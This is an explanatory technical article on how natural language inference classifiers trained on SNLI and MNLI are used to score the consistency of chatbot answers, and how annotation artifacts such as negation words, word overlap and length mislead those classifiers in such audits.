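# Shortcuts in natural language inference models that grade the consistency of chatbot decisions

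## How an NLI model comes to grade a chatbot's decisions

Decision consistency is the degree to which a chatbot reaches the same decision when someone repeats a question, rewords it or asks it in another context. To measure it, auditors have to compare answers written in free prose, and two answers can give the same advice with hardly a phrase in common. Comparing thousands of pairs by hand is too much work, so many auditors use a small classifier that other researchers built for a different purpose, natural language inference.

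Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, makes another text, the hypothesis, true, false or neither. An auditor can use an NLI model as a contradiction detector, to decide whether two answers conflict. Most detectors were trained on SNLI and MNLI, two large collections of English sentence pairs in which the wording partly reveals the correct label. A detector may therefore score well on test pairs from these collections without having learned to compare two texts, and an audit that relies on it can be wrong without the final number showing it.

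### Three labels and three probabilities

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave the crowd workers who wrote SNLI an example of each label. The premise is the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". Given that premise, "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so the label is entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false, since the dogs cannot run and sit at once, so the label is contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may be true or false, so the label is neutral.

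Entailment depends on the order of the two texts. "Dogs are in a field" entails "animals are outdoors", but swapping them changes the label to neutral, because the animals could be cows on a road. Contradiction should hold in either order, since if the first text rules out the second, the second also rules out the first. A trained classifier may still label the two orders differently, because it scores each one as a separate input.

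The usual detector is a cross-encoder, a model that takes both texts joined in one sequence, so that the computation can relate any word of the hypothesis to any word of the premise. Its output is three raw numbers, one per label. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_{\text{entailment}}} + e^{z_{\text{neutral}}} + e^{z_{\text{contradiction}}}}$$

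Here $z_k$ is the raw number for label $k$. The sample code for *deberta v3 base mnli* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, applies this formula to a premise about a viewer who liked a film at first and then found it disappointing, with the hypothesis "The movie was good". A larger classifier on the site, *nli-deberta-v3-large*, was trained on both SNLI and MNLI. Both classifiers build on DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model much smaller than a modern chatbot. The sample code for both also turns on truncation, so if the premise and hypothesis together exceed the input limit, the software cuts the excess and scores what remains, without any sign of the cut in the three probabilities.

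### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MNLI

SNLI contains 570,152 sentence pairs. Bowman and colleagues took nearly all the premises from captions in an existing photo collection and had about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk write three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The workers never saw the photos. Their captions averaged 8.3 tokens (a token is roughly a word), compared with 14.1 for the premises. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

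Bowman and colleagues tied both sentences in each pair to a single photographed scene, a choice that matters for audits. A report that a boat sank in the Pacific contradicts a report that one sank in the Atlantic only if both describe the same sinking. Without that assumption, they noted, only sweeping universal statements would ever contradict each other. But if annotators always assumed that two sentences described the same event, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court would contradict one about somebody's lunch. The one-scene convention only partly fits decision audits. Two answers to one question do concern one decision, but advice often lists several things worth doing, and "change your password" does not rule out "turn on two-factor login" the way running rules out sitting. A detector that applied the convention to advice would mistake a second suggestion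 for a conflict.

Photo captions are also a narrow kind of English. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) pointed out in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that captions rarely involve belief or modality, which are expressed by words like "know" and "should". Advice often uses "should". Their corpus, MNLI, has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres that include government reports, travel guides, telephone calls and fiction. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training portion of 392,702 pairs. The 387 workers had much the same task as before. They read a line, then wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be, and one that was definitely incorrect.

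MNLI's definition of entailment covers a hypothesis that is "necessarily true or appropriate" given the premise, so its labels can apply to some extent to recommendations such as "repair it", which are not strictly true or false. But MNLI's texts are short. Premises average 22.3 words, and the longest hypothesis in the corpus has 70, so an auditor who uses several paragraphs of advice as the hypothesis is using a longer one than any in MNLI.

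In both corpora, people wrote hypotheses three at a time to fit requested labels, which left clues to the labels in the wording. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that a simple text classifier could often predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

### From repeated questions to scored pairs

In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited five models using 270 requests for advice on digital security and privacy, taken from real chatbot conversations. They put each request to each model ten times, which gave 45 pairs of answers. For each question they had a checklist of what a correct answer should cover, and three large language models extracted the sentences relevant to each item. The nli-deberta-v3-large classifier compared only those sentences, scoring entailment in both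 directions for each pair. The team counted a question as consistently answered if the average score over the 45 pairs exceeded 0.5.

Other researchers vary almost every step. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, sampled 20 answers to the same prompt, making 190 pairs, at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the output is). They also reworded the prompt with the temperature at zero, so that differences between answers would come from the wording, not chance. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) compares smaller units by breaking each reasoning trace into single claims and lining up the claims of one trace with those of another.

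An NLI model can score entailment in both directions, and how the two scores are combined can determine whether a pair of answers passes as consistent. Suppose answer B repeats everything in answer A and adds a tip. B might entail A with probability 0.95, while A entails B with probability only 0.15. With a cut-off of 0.5, the pair passes on the mean (0.55) but fails on the minimum (0.15). *A Reference-Free Score* uses the mean. *BiCon-Gate* (2026), a method for checking rewritten dialogue, uses the lower of the two entailment probabilities and the higher of the two contradiction probabilities, so that a conflict in either direction counts against the pair.

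The cut-off is less reliable than it looks, because a classifier that gives a probability of 0.9 may not be right nine times in ten. BiCon-Gate corrects for this by dividing the classifier's raw outputs by 4.96, the constant that best fitted its validation data, before the softmax. After the division, a gap of 5 between the raw outputs for two labels means odds of about 2.7 to 1 instead of about 148 to 1. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) leaves its DeBERTa classifier's probabilities unadjusted and uses one fixed pair of thresholds for all datasets and models. This keeps the comparison between models uniform, but it does not show how often the classifier is right when its score is above the threshold.

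### Three common scores

The simplest summary is the contradiction rate, the share of pairs that the detector flags as contradictions. If it flags 9 of 45 pairs, the rate is 0.2. *Eval4Sim* (2026), a framework for testing chatbots that play a persona, computes this rate over pairs of utterances by the same speaker within five turns of each other. It counts a contradiction only when the detector's confidence is at least 0.7.

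A second score keeps the probabilities instead of cutting them off. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *D-SMART*, compared each turn of a conversation with the dialogue before it and computed

$$\text{score} = \frac{(P_{\text{entailment}} - P_{\text{contradiction}}) + 1}{2}$$

A turn scores 1 if the classifier is certain of entailment and 0 if it is certain of contradiction. A score of 0.5 is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the classifier finds the turn wholly neutral or that it splits evenly between entailment and contradiction. If a chatbot keeps bringing up new material that contradicts nothing, its score will still drift towards 0.5.

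The last of the three rests on bidirectional entailment clustering, which puts two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. Shrivastava and colleagues turned the groups into a number. For $n$ answers, with $|C_i|$ the size of the cluster that holds answer $i$,

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (n - |C_i|)}{n^2 - n}$$

If five answers fall into clusters of three and two, each answer in the larger cluster contributes 5 − 3 = 2, and each in the smaller contributes 5 − 2 = 3. The sum is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, the denominator is 25 − 5 = 20, and the score is 0.6. If all five answers are in separate clusters, each contributes 4, and the score is 20/20 = 1.0. The score is the share of pairs whose members are in different clusters, which is 6 of 10 in the first case and 10 of 10 in the second.

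The formula does not take contradiction into account, so five answers that agree on everything important but each add a different remark get the worst possible score. Shrivastava and colleagues encountered this problem in preliminary tests. Their answers were several sentences long, most pairs came out neutral in both directions, and the scores were so uniformly high that the team switched to a different measure. A smaller weakness is that the procedure compares a new answer with only one member of an existing cluster, on the assumption that all members are equivalent. This works for logical entailment, which is transitive, but a classifier's judgments may not be, in which case the order in which the answers arrive can change the clusters.

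### Reversals, side conflicts and added detail

Suppose someone asks whether to repair or replace an old washing machine, and a chatbot gives these two answers on two occasions (the example is invented):

- Answer A: "You should repair it. A new door seal costs about 40 dollars."
- Answer B: "You should replace it. A new door seal costs about 90 dollars, and a newer machine uses less water."

The answers differ in three ways. One recommends repair and the other replacement, which is a decision reversal because the two actions are incompatible answers to the same question. The answers also give different prices for the seal, which is a conflict over a side detail. At least one price is wrong, but repair could be sound advice at either. The remark about water is added detail that is compatible with answer A.

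Changing answer A in one respect at a time shows how each difference affects the scores. The table assumes a classifier that makes no mistakes.

| The only change in B | Label with A as premise | Label with B as premise | Flagged as contradiction | Mean of the two D-SMART scores | Same cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Replace" for "repair" (reversal) | contradiction | contradiction | yes | 0 | no |
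| 90 dollars for 40 (side conflict) | contradiction | contradiction | yes | 0 | no |
| Remark on water (added detail) | neutral | entailment | no | 0.75 | no |

Clustering treats all three cases alike. The contradiction rate and the D-SMART score separate out added detail, but they do not distinguish a reversed decision from a disagreement over the price of a seal, because one false clause makes a whole hypothesis false. This follows from what the labels mean, so a better classifier would not fix it.

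Real answers are less clear-cut than the washing machine example. Kim and colleagues read some of the inconsistent pairs in their audit and sorted them into contradictions and differences in specificity. In one contradiction, a model said on one run that HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, guarantees both encryption and domain validation, and on another that it guarantees only encryption. These answers conflict on a fact, but a reader might well do the same thing after either. In their example of a difference in specificity, two answers agreed on the default Linux file permissions, but one also recommended stricter settings for private data. Those answers lead a user with private data to different settings, so this difference is arguably more consequential than the contradiction.

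An auditor who cares only about reversals can reduce each answer to its decision before comparing answers. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a second language model extracts a binary decision from each piece of free-text medical advice, with instructions to look for explicit recommendations rather than discussion. Agreement can then be counted. This works because each case has two known options, which is often not true of open-ended advice.

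The other alternative is an LLM judge, a large language model that grades text according to a prompt. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) gives the judge all the answers at once, prompts it to group those that express compatible positions, and warns it not to manufacture contradictions. Compatibility is a looser test than mutual entailment, so a remark about water would not split a group. But the prompt treats both incompatible decisions and incompatible claims as contradictions, so the price of the seal would still count as one.

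### Why auditors still choose these detectors

The plainest reason to use an NLI model is cost. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, and the audit by Kim and colleagues has 270 × 5 × 45 = 60,750 pairs, or 121,500 comparisons when each pair is compared in both directions. A small classifier can run these on an ordinary graphics card, with no fee per comparison. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), a study of clinical chatbots, cites earlier work in which DeBERTa-based NLI models matched the 89.9% accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o at orders of magnitude lower cost. That figure comes from question answering, though, and is weak evidence that the models can tell whether two pieces of advice conflict. NLI classifiers also differ in their training data. The one in *Revisiting NLI* (2025), which argues for NLI as a cheap way to grade chatbot answers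 against a reference, was trained on 33 datasets, not just SNLI and MNLI.

Another reason to use an NLI model is repeatability. A downloaded classifier with frozen weights will give the same pair practically the same score next year, whereas the company behind a hosted LLM judge can update or withdraw it. LLM judges have biases too. When Kim and colleagues had three commercial models grade the quality of answers, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their own answers the highest average marks. Lei and colleagues turned to NLI because GPT-4 can miss a contradiction in a well-written reply when it grades the reply as a whole. Embedding distance, which compares texts as points in a numerical space, costs even less to run, but it can place contradictory claims close together.

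For these reasons the detectors are still used in 2026, although most of the new work applies them to tasks related to the decision audit. In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) put two answers in the same cluster if a DeBERTa model scores entailment at 0.5 or higher in both directions, and use the spread of the clusters as one sign among many that a chatbot is making things up. *Privacy Washing* (2026) looks for companies whose privacy policies contradict themselves. It scores pairs of statements with a smaller version of the classifier that Kim and colleagues used, also trained on SNLI and MNLI, and leaves the final verdict to a panel of LLM judges. The panel can reject false alarms but can't recover contradictions that the earlier filters didn't pass on.

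## Surface cues in SNLI and MNLI, and whether trained models rely on them

A hypothesis-only test measures how accurately a classifier can label sentence pairs when it is trained on only the second sentence, the hypothesis, and never sees the first, the premise. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly. On MNLI it reached 53.9% for genres in the training data and 52.3% for other genres. Always guessing the most common label scores between 34% and 36%. Because the classifier never saw the premises, its accuracy above that baseline must come from regularities in how the workers wrote the hypotheses.

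These regularities are annotation artifacts, and most look like the habits of people working quickly. The easiest way to write a false sentence about a caption is to deny it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are typical of contradictions. Another way is to name an activity that rules out most others, such as "sleeping", which is among the strongest contradiction cues in SNLI. "Cat" is too, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. To write a true sentence, workers made the caption vaguer by changing a dog to an animal, a guitar to an instrument, or an exact number to "some" or "at least". To write a neutral sentence, they added a plausible detail that the caption left open, using words like "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because". The instructions may have caused some of this. Their sample entailment for the two dogs in a field was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal"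 and "outdoors" are among SNLI's five strongest entailment cues.

Added detail also tends to make neutral hypotheses longer. Their median length in SNLI is 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. MNLI has the same length pattern, but it is weaker.

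### How strongly a word is tied to a label

The word lists come from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}$$

In an invented set of 900 hypotheses, 300 for each label, 30 contain "never" and 27 of those are contradictions. Then $p(w,l)$ is 27/900 = 0.03, $p(w)$ is 30/900 and $p(l)$ is 1/3. If the word and the label were unrelated, they would occur together in about 10 hypotheses. The ratio of 27 to 10 is 2.7, and its natural logarithm, about 0.99, is the word's score for contradiction. A word spread evenly over the labels scores 0. With three equally common labels, the highest possible score is log 3, about 1.10, for a word that occurs with only one label.

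A word that occurs only once reaches that maximum by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before computing the score. A word used three times, always in contradictions, then has counts of 103 for contradiction and 100 for each of the other two labels, which is almost even. A word used 1,000 times, also always in contradictions, has counts of 1,100, 100 and 100 and keeps a high score.

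Even the strongest cues are uncommon. "Nobody" appears in 0.1% of SNLI's contradictions, and "no" appears in 7.6% of MNLI's. No single word could raise a classifier's accuracy to 67%, so that accuracy must come from many cues that each contribute a little. Banning a handful of words would therefore leave most of the information about the labels in place.

Two-word phrases can be even more strongly tied to a single label. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) ranked the phrases in SNLI by a measure related to PMI that also gives weight to frequency. "Nobody is" ranked first for contradiction. It occurs 1,784 times in the training data, always in a contradiction. "Nobody has" occurs 340 times, also always in a contradiction, and "is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, 86% of them in contradictions.

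### Captions as complete descriptions

"Nobody is" can signal contradiction this consistently partly because captions usually describe somebody doing something. If the caption is "A boy in a large pool", the quickest false sentence to write is "Nobody is in a pool". Román Jaimes also points to a convention for reading captions. Bowman and colleagues had annotators assume that both sentences describe one scene, but Román Jaimes says that in practice readers also treat the caption as a complete account of everything prominent in the photo, so a person, object or action that it leaves out counts as absent. On that reading, "A dog runs across a field" contradicts "A cat is asleep on the grass", although one field could hold both animals.

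The convention can't apply to everything, or SNLI would have no neutral pairs. The stick in "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" isn't in the caption either, yet the official label is neutral. So the convention covers prominent things but not small details, and each annotator had to decide what was prominent.

This stronger convention fits advice even less well than the one-scene assumption does, because an answer that never mentions two-factor login has not advised against it.

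Sentence pairs collected in other ways have different regularities. In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) turned questions and answers into statements, so that "Who called Taylor?" and "Liz" became "Liz called Taylor". They looked for the known cues in 2,000 pairs built from questions about film plots. Negation no longer marked the non-entailed pairs, vague words no longer marked the entailed ones, and length had little to do with the label. The sample is small and its labels only separate entailment from non-entailment, but the result suggests that the cues come from asking workers to write sentences for a given label rather than from English itself.

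### Word overlap and HANS

Even when words in the hypothesis give away the label, a trained model may not rely on them, because it receives both sentences and could learn to compare them instead. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by splitting each test set in two. They called the pairs that fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone "easy" and the others "hard", then tested three full NLI models on both subsets. The best of the three scored 93.4% on the easy subset of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard subset. On MNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. The scores on the hard subsets are well above chance, so the models made some use of the premise. The gap between easy and hard pairs suggests that the models also rely on giveaway words, but pairs with such words may also be easier to judge by comparing the two sentences.

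A cleaner design uses pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built such a set, called HANS, to test word overlap. They suspected that models had learned to predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. Given the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", this rule is right about the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" but wrong about "The actor was paid by the judge". Training on MNLI does little to discourage the rule, since 2,158 of its training pairs support it and only 261 go against it. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a second shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever only the premise is negated.

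HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs made from 30 templates, and the overlap rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a Google language model that many later classifiers, such as DeBERTa, build on. All four almost always recognised true entailments. On the pairs where the rule fails, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while random guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set but 0% on the pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

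Crowd workers also found HANS hard, with 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well whether or not the right answer was entailment. The models made almost all their errors on examples where the right answer was non-entailment. BERT does well on grammar tests that require telling subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attributed its failures mostly to the training data, which had not taught it to use that knowledge for inference.

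### Stress tests with meaningless additions

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, had tried a different approach a year earlier. They began by reading a sample of a leading model's mistakes on MNLI. High or low word overlap accounted for 29% of the errors, and a strong negation word for 13%. They then added statements that are true whatever the premise says, which leaves the correct label as it was:

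- To lower the overlap, they added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis.
- To add a negation word, they put "and false is not true" there instead.
- To lengthen the premise, they attached "and true is true" to it five times.

The leading model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 47.2% with the overlap phrase, 39.5% with the negation phrase and 48.2% with the longer premise. The negation phrase lowered accuracy by an average of 23.4 points across the six models in the study.

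Naik and colleagues found that the additional errors behind that last figure were false neutrals. The models labelled no more pairs as contradictions than before, so the figure does not show that "not" makes models predict contradiction. More likely, the phrase caused the errors by adding several words with no counterpart in the premise, which lowered the overlap. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) reports that a classifier whose features were overlap and negation words lost little accuracy on these tests, although it should have done very badly. The added phrases may therefore affect models in some other way too.

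In a less famous test from the same work, Naik and colleagues replaced one word in a sentence with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". This test bears more directly on reversed decisions, because two answers that match except for "repair" and "replace" differ in the same way. The correct label for such pairs is nearly always contradiction. On pairs from MNLI's familiar genres, the six models got between 6% and 36% right, and on average 86% of their errors were predictions of entailment. The models did no better than chance on pairs that differed in a number.

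These results cover only older models, since the stress tests used models that predate BERT and HANS came out before DeBERTa. They still show that a model can score high on MNLI yet fail almost completely on simple reversals.

### Which cues move a newer classifier

Language models now make it practical to search for cues automatically and test each one separately. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) prompted a large language model to propose surface patterns in MNLI as short pieces of code, such as a check for negation words in the hypothesis. They kept ten of the 625 candidates, each reliably associated with a label. For each pattern, they had GPT-4o rewrite sentence pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If a classifier's probability for the associated label drops after the rewrite, the classifier was relying on the pattern or on something else the rewrite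 removed.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more thorough pretraining, relied on six. These are four of the six that affected both:

| Pattern | Associated label | Average drop in that label's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | entailment | 15.0 points |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 11.1 points |
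| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one of the two texts | contradiction | 8.6 points |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 7.9 points |

The pattern most strongly associated with contradiction in the data is a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis. Neither model met the test's criterion for relying on this pattern, so a word's association with a label in the training data does not show that a model relies on it. The drops are upper bounds on the effect of a single cue, because a rewrite that removes one cue often removes others that occur with it. Ravuru and Srivastava had 100 of the rewrites checked, and 94 had kept the correct label.

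Words that never appeared in their training data can also mislead classifiers. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) added one piece of slang filler, such as "no cap" or "tbh", to the end of each hypothesis without changing its meaning. On SNLI, the accuracy of ELECTRA-small, which has 14 million parameters, fell from 89.1% to 80.2%. RoBERTa-large, which is about 25 times the size, fell from 93.1% to 89.8%. The small model's errors tended towards contradiction, and it labelled 14% of true entailments and 17% of neutral pairs that way. When Aluguvelly replaced words with emoji instead, those shares were 4% and 9%, and more of the errors were false neutrals. The small model's vocabulary has no emoji, so the software passes it a blank symbol in place of the word.

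This is a little hard to reconcile with the stress tests. A meaningless phrase containing "not" pushed older models towards neutral, while slang fillers, only one of which ("no cap") contains a negation word, pushed a newer model towards contradiction. Extra words clearly do harm, but I would not trust a guess about which way an untested detector will err.

### Large language models on damaged and fresh text

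Auditors who distrust small classifiers often use an LLM judge instead, and the LLM was probably trained on MNLI or similar text. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested whether such models also benefit from the cues. They corrupted sentence pairs, for example by deleting every noun, and measured how much accuracy remained for eight large language models and for small trained classifiers. They compared results on MNLI with results on ANLI, which has fewer cues because its annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models.

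Their measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{damaged}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance, which is 33.3% for three labels. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on clean MNLI and 72.8% without nouns, so it kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or 72%. For most of the large models, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first corrected for a tendency to repeat one answer on damaged text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gave the same label to 87% of MNLI pairs without nouns. It kept 22% of its points above chance based on raw accuracy, and 49% after the correction.

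Without nouns, every system that answers directly kept 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70% on MNLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, had a smaller gap between the tasks, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though this result comes from one model and 400 pairs per task.

The evidence suggests that memorised test items do not explain the gap, although MNLI has been public for years. OLMo's training text is searchable, and pairs whose premises appear in it lost about as much accuracy as the others. For the three models that retained the most accuracy on MNLI, removing the nouns reduced accuracy less on easy pairs, which a classifier could label from the hypothesis alone, than on hard ones. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no" and "never",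 the easy pairs lost more accuracy than the hard ones. GPT-4o and the other commercially hosted models did not show this pattern on MNLI.

To rule out memory altogether, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Fourteen volunteers labelled them, and only pairs whose labels matched the intended one stayed in. Language models had written 168 of the hypotheses under MNLI's instructions and 148 under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. The other 52 pairs came from revisions of Wikipedia articles. The results for the two written sets were:

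| What remains of the text | Kept on MNLI-style pairs | Kept on cue-free pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

In the first condition, all eight models kept more on the MNLI-style pairs. In the second, which left out Grok 4.7, the other seven models all kept more on the cue-free pairs. MNLI-style text loses its advantage when its function words are removed, which is consistent with those words carrying the cues. The sets also differ in other ways; for example, the cue-free hypotheses are longer. Most pairs had only one annotator.

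Large models can compare two sentences without these cues, scoring 93–98% on intact cue-free pairs. But they can also use the cues when the rest of the text is damaged, so a high score on MNLI doesn't show whether a model is comparing the sentences or relying on cues. Robustness to damage doesn't always point to a shortcut either. On yes/no questions from biomedicine, models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance with no evidence passage, most likely because they already knew the answers. An LLM judge with existing opinions about washing machines might similarly rely on those opinions instead of the text it is given.

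### Whether newer data or debiasing removes the problem

Developers have known about these cues since 2018, and some have tried to deal with them by adding harder training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested a RoBERTa-large classifier trained on SNLI, MNLI, ANLI and a set of fact-checking pairs. It averaged 56% on ANLI and kept 24% of its above-chance accuracy there without nouns. But they ran this classifier only on ANLI, so the result does not show whether the extra training made it rely less on cues in ordinary MNLI-style text. ANLI also contains cues, since a hypothesis-only classifier reaches 42–43% on it.

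Counterfactual training is meant to stop models from relying on surface cues. Román Jaimes took hypotheses that contain a strong cue and had a language model make small changes to the premise until the label flipped. Each hypothesis then appears in two examples with different labels, so its wording no longer predicts the label. ELECTRA-small classified both examples correctly in 63.5% of these pairs before counterfactual training, and in 81.0% after training on a mix of new and original examples. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell from 89.4% to 88.4% with the mix, and to 84.1% when it was trained on the new examples alone.

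The improvement is real and took little effort, but it comes from one small model on one dataset, and the same procedure produced both the training pairs and the 468 couples in the test. The training also poses a problem for audits. The models that checked the new pairs were instructed to treat the premise as an exhaustive description of the scene, so the training weakens the link between "nobody" and contradiction but reinforces the tendency to treat whatever the premise omits as false.

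Changes to the training data tend to work best on the specific fault they were meant to fix. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, and BERT then did very well on HANS. When they left out true entailments with passive premises, BERT scored 0% on those, probably because it had learned a new rule that passive premises never entail anything. Naik and colleagues retrained a model on pairs with "and false is not true" attached. It scored 68.9% on pairs with that phrase and 49.0% on pairs with "green is not red". Deleting the easy pairs can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that if every contradiction containing "no" is removed, "no" becomes a cue for the other two labels.

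Ravuru and Srivastava compared several debiasing methods that work on the model instead. The best one raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from about 52% to 65%, where always predicting entailment scores 50%. RoBERTa started at 74% and gained about four points. Better pretraining thus improved HANS accuracy more than debiasing did. A closely related method left BERT at 23–30% on the three parts of ANLI, below chance.

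Developers can also have language models write the training data, hoping to avoid the crowd workers' habits. The new pairs from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis are a small test of this. When the language models worked from MNLI's instructions and examples, they reproduced its cues, if anything more strongly. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI labelled 65.5% of the models' hypotheses correctly, compared with 54.3% on MNLI itself, and 39% of the models' contradictions contained a negation word. When the instructions ruled out the known cues, the classifier's accuracy fell to 41.9%. However, a classifier trained on MNLI can detect only the cues in MNLI, and machine-written text may well have others.

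### Errors to expect in an audit

None of these studies ran a DeBERTa detector on pairs of chatbot answers, so we can only predict how the cues would affect an audit. The table gives an invented pair for each of the main cues.

| First answer (premise) | Second answer (hypothesis) | True relation | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep the old machine." | "Do not replace it." | same decision | contradiction, because of "not" |
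| "Pay off the loan before you invest." | "Invest before you pay off the loan." | reversal | entailment, because the words match |
| "Repair it." | Four paragraphs on costs that end by recommending a new machine | reversal | neutral, because the hypothesis is long |
| "Change your password." | "Turn on two-factor login." | compatible advice | contradiction, because the first answer omits the login |

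The evidence for the four rows is uneven. The evidence for negation is direct, but the effect is small. A shift of about 8 points would move a pair with a contradiction probability of 0.45 over a cut-off of 0.5, but not a pair at 0.10. The overlap error is the best documented of the four in older models, and RoBERTa's score on HANS suggests that a DeBERTa detector would make it less often. The length prediction extrapolates from a finding about single sentences to answers many times as long. The last row is based only on how annotators read captions, because none of these studies measured whether a trained detector applies the same convention to advice.

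Scoring each pair in both directions should help with length, because the longer answer is the hypothesis in only one direction. It may not help with negation. Ravuru and Srivastava found that a word like "never" in just one of the texts, whether premise or hypothesis, raises the probability of contradiction. If that carries over to advice, a chatbot that sometimes tells users to keep a code private and sometimes tells them never to share it would look inconsistent in either order. Short answers that repeat the question's wording share most of their words, so a detector that treats word overlap as a sign of entailment would tend to miss reversals between them.

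## Tests on answers known to agree: what length and wording do to the verdict

To measure how often an NLI model misjudges chatbot answers, researchers need pairs of answers whose true relation they already know. Factual questions are a convenient source because two answers that both match the reference answer agree on what the question asked, whatever else they contain. Factual questions differ from requests for advice, but a model that misses agreement on who wrote a book will probably also miss agreement on whether to replace a washing machine.

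Some of these misses would occur even with a perfect classifier, because adding detail to one answer can stop the other from entailing it, as the remark on water did in the washing machine example. "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859" entails the short answer "Charles Darwin", but the short answer does not entail the longer one because it doesn't give the year.

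Longer answers are less likely to entail each other, even when they agree, because one text entails another only if it supports every claim in it. Suppose two answers recommend the same thing, each makes ten further claims, and each claim has a 90% chance of being supported by the other answer. If the claims are independent, the probability of entailment is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ in a given direction and $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ in both. Real claims are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate the effect. The effect would help explain the many neutral pairs in the wargame study by Shrivastava and colleagues.

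### When agreement scores worse than contradiction

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, give an example in which a consistent model looks no better than an inconsistent one. They asked two versions of Llama, Meta's open language model, where Albert Einstein was born, and sampled ten answers from each:

| Number of answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ulm, Germany | Ulm, Germany |
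| 3 | Baden-Württemberg, Germany | Bern, Switzerland |
| 2 | Germany | Vienna, Austria |

The larger model's answers are all true and differ only in precision, since Ulm is in Baden-Württemberg. The smaller model's answers name three different countries. Clustering by mutual entailment gives three groups in both cases. Researchers often turn such groups into a single number called semantic entropy:

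$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of cluster $c$, which in this example also reflects the probability the model assigned to each answer. The entropy is zero if all the answers are in one cluster and rises as they spread out. It was 1.39 bits for the consistent model and 1.34 bits for the one that contradicted itself.

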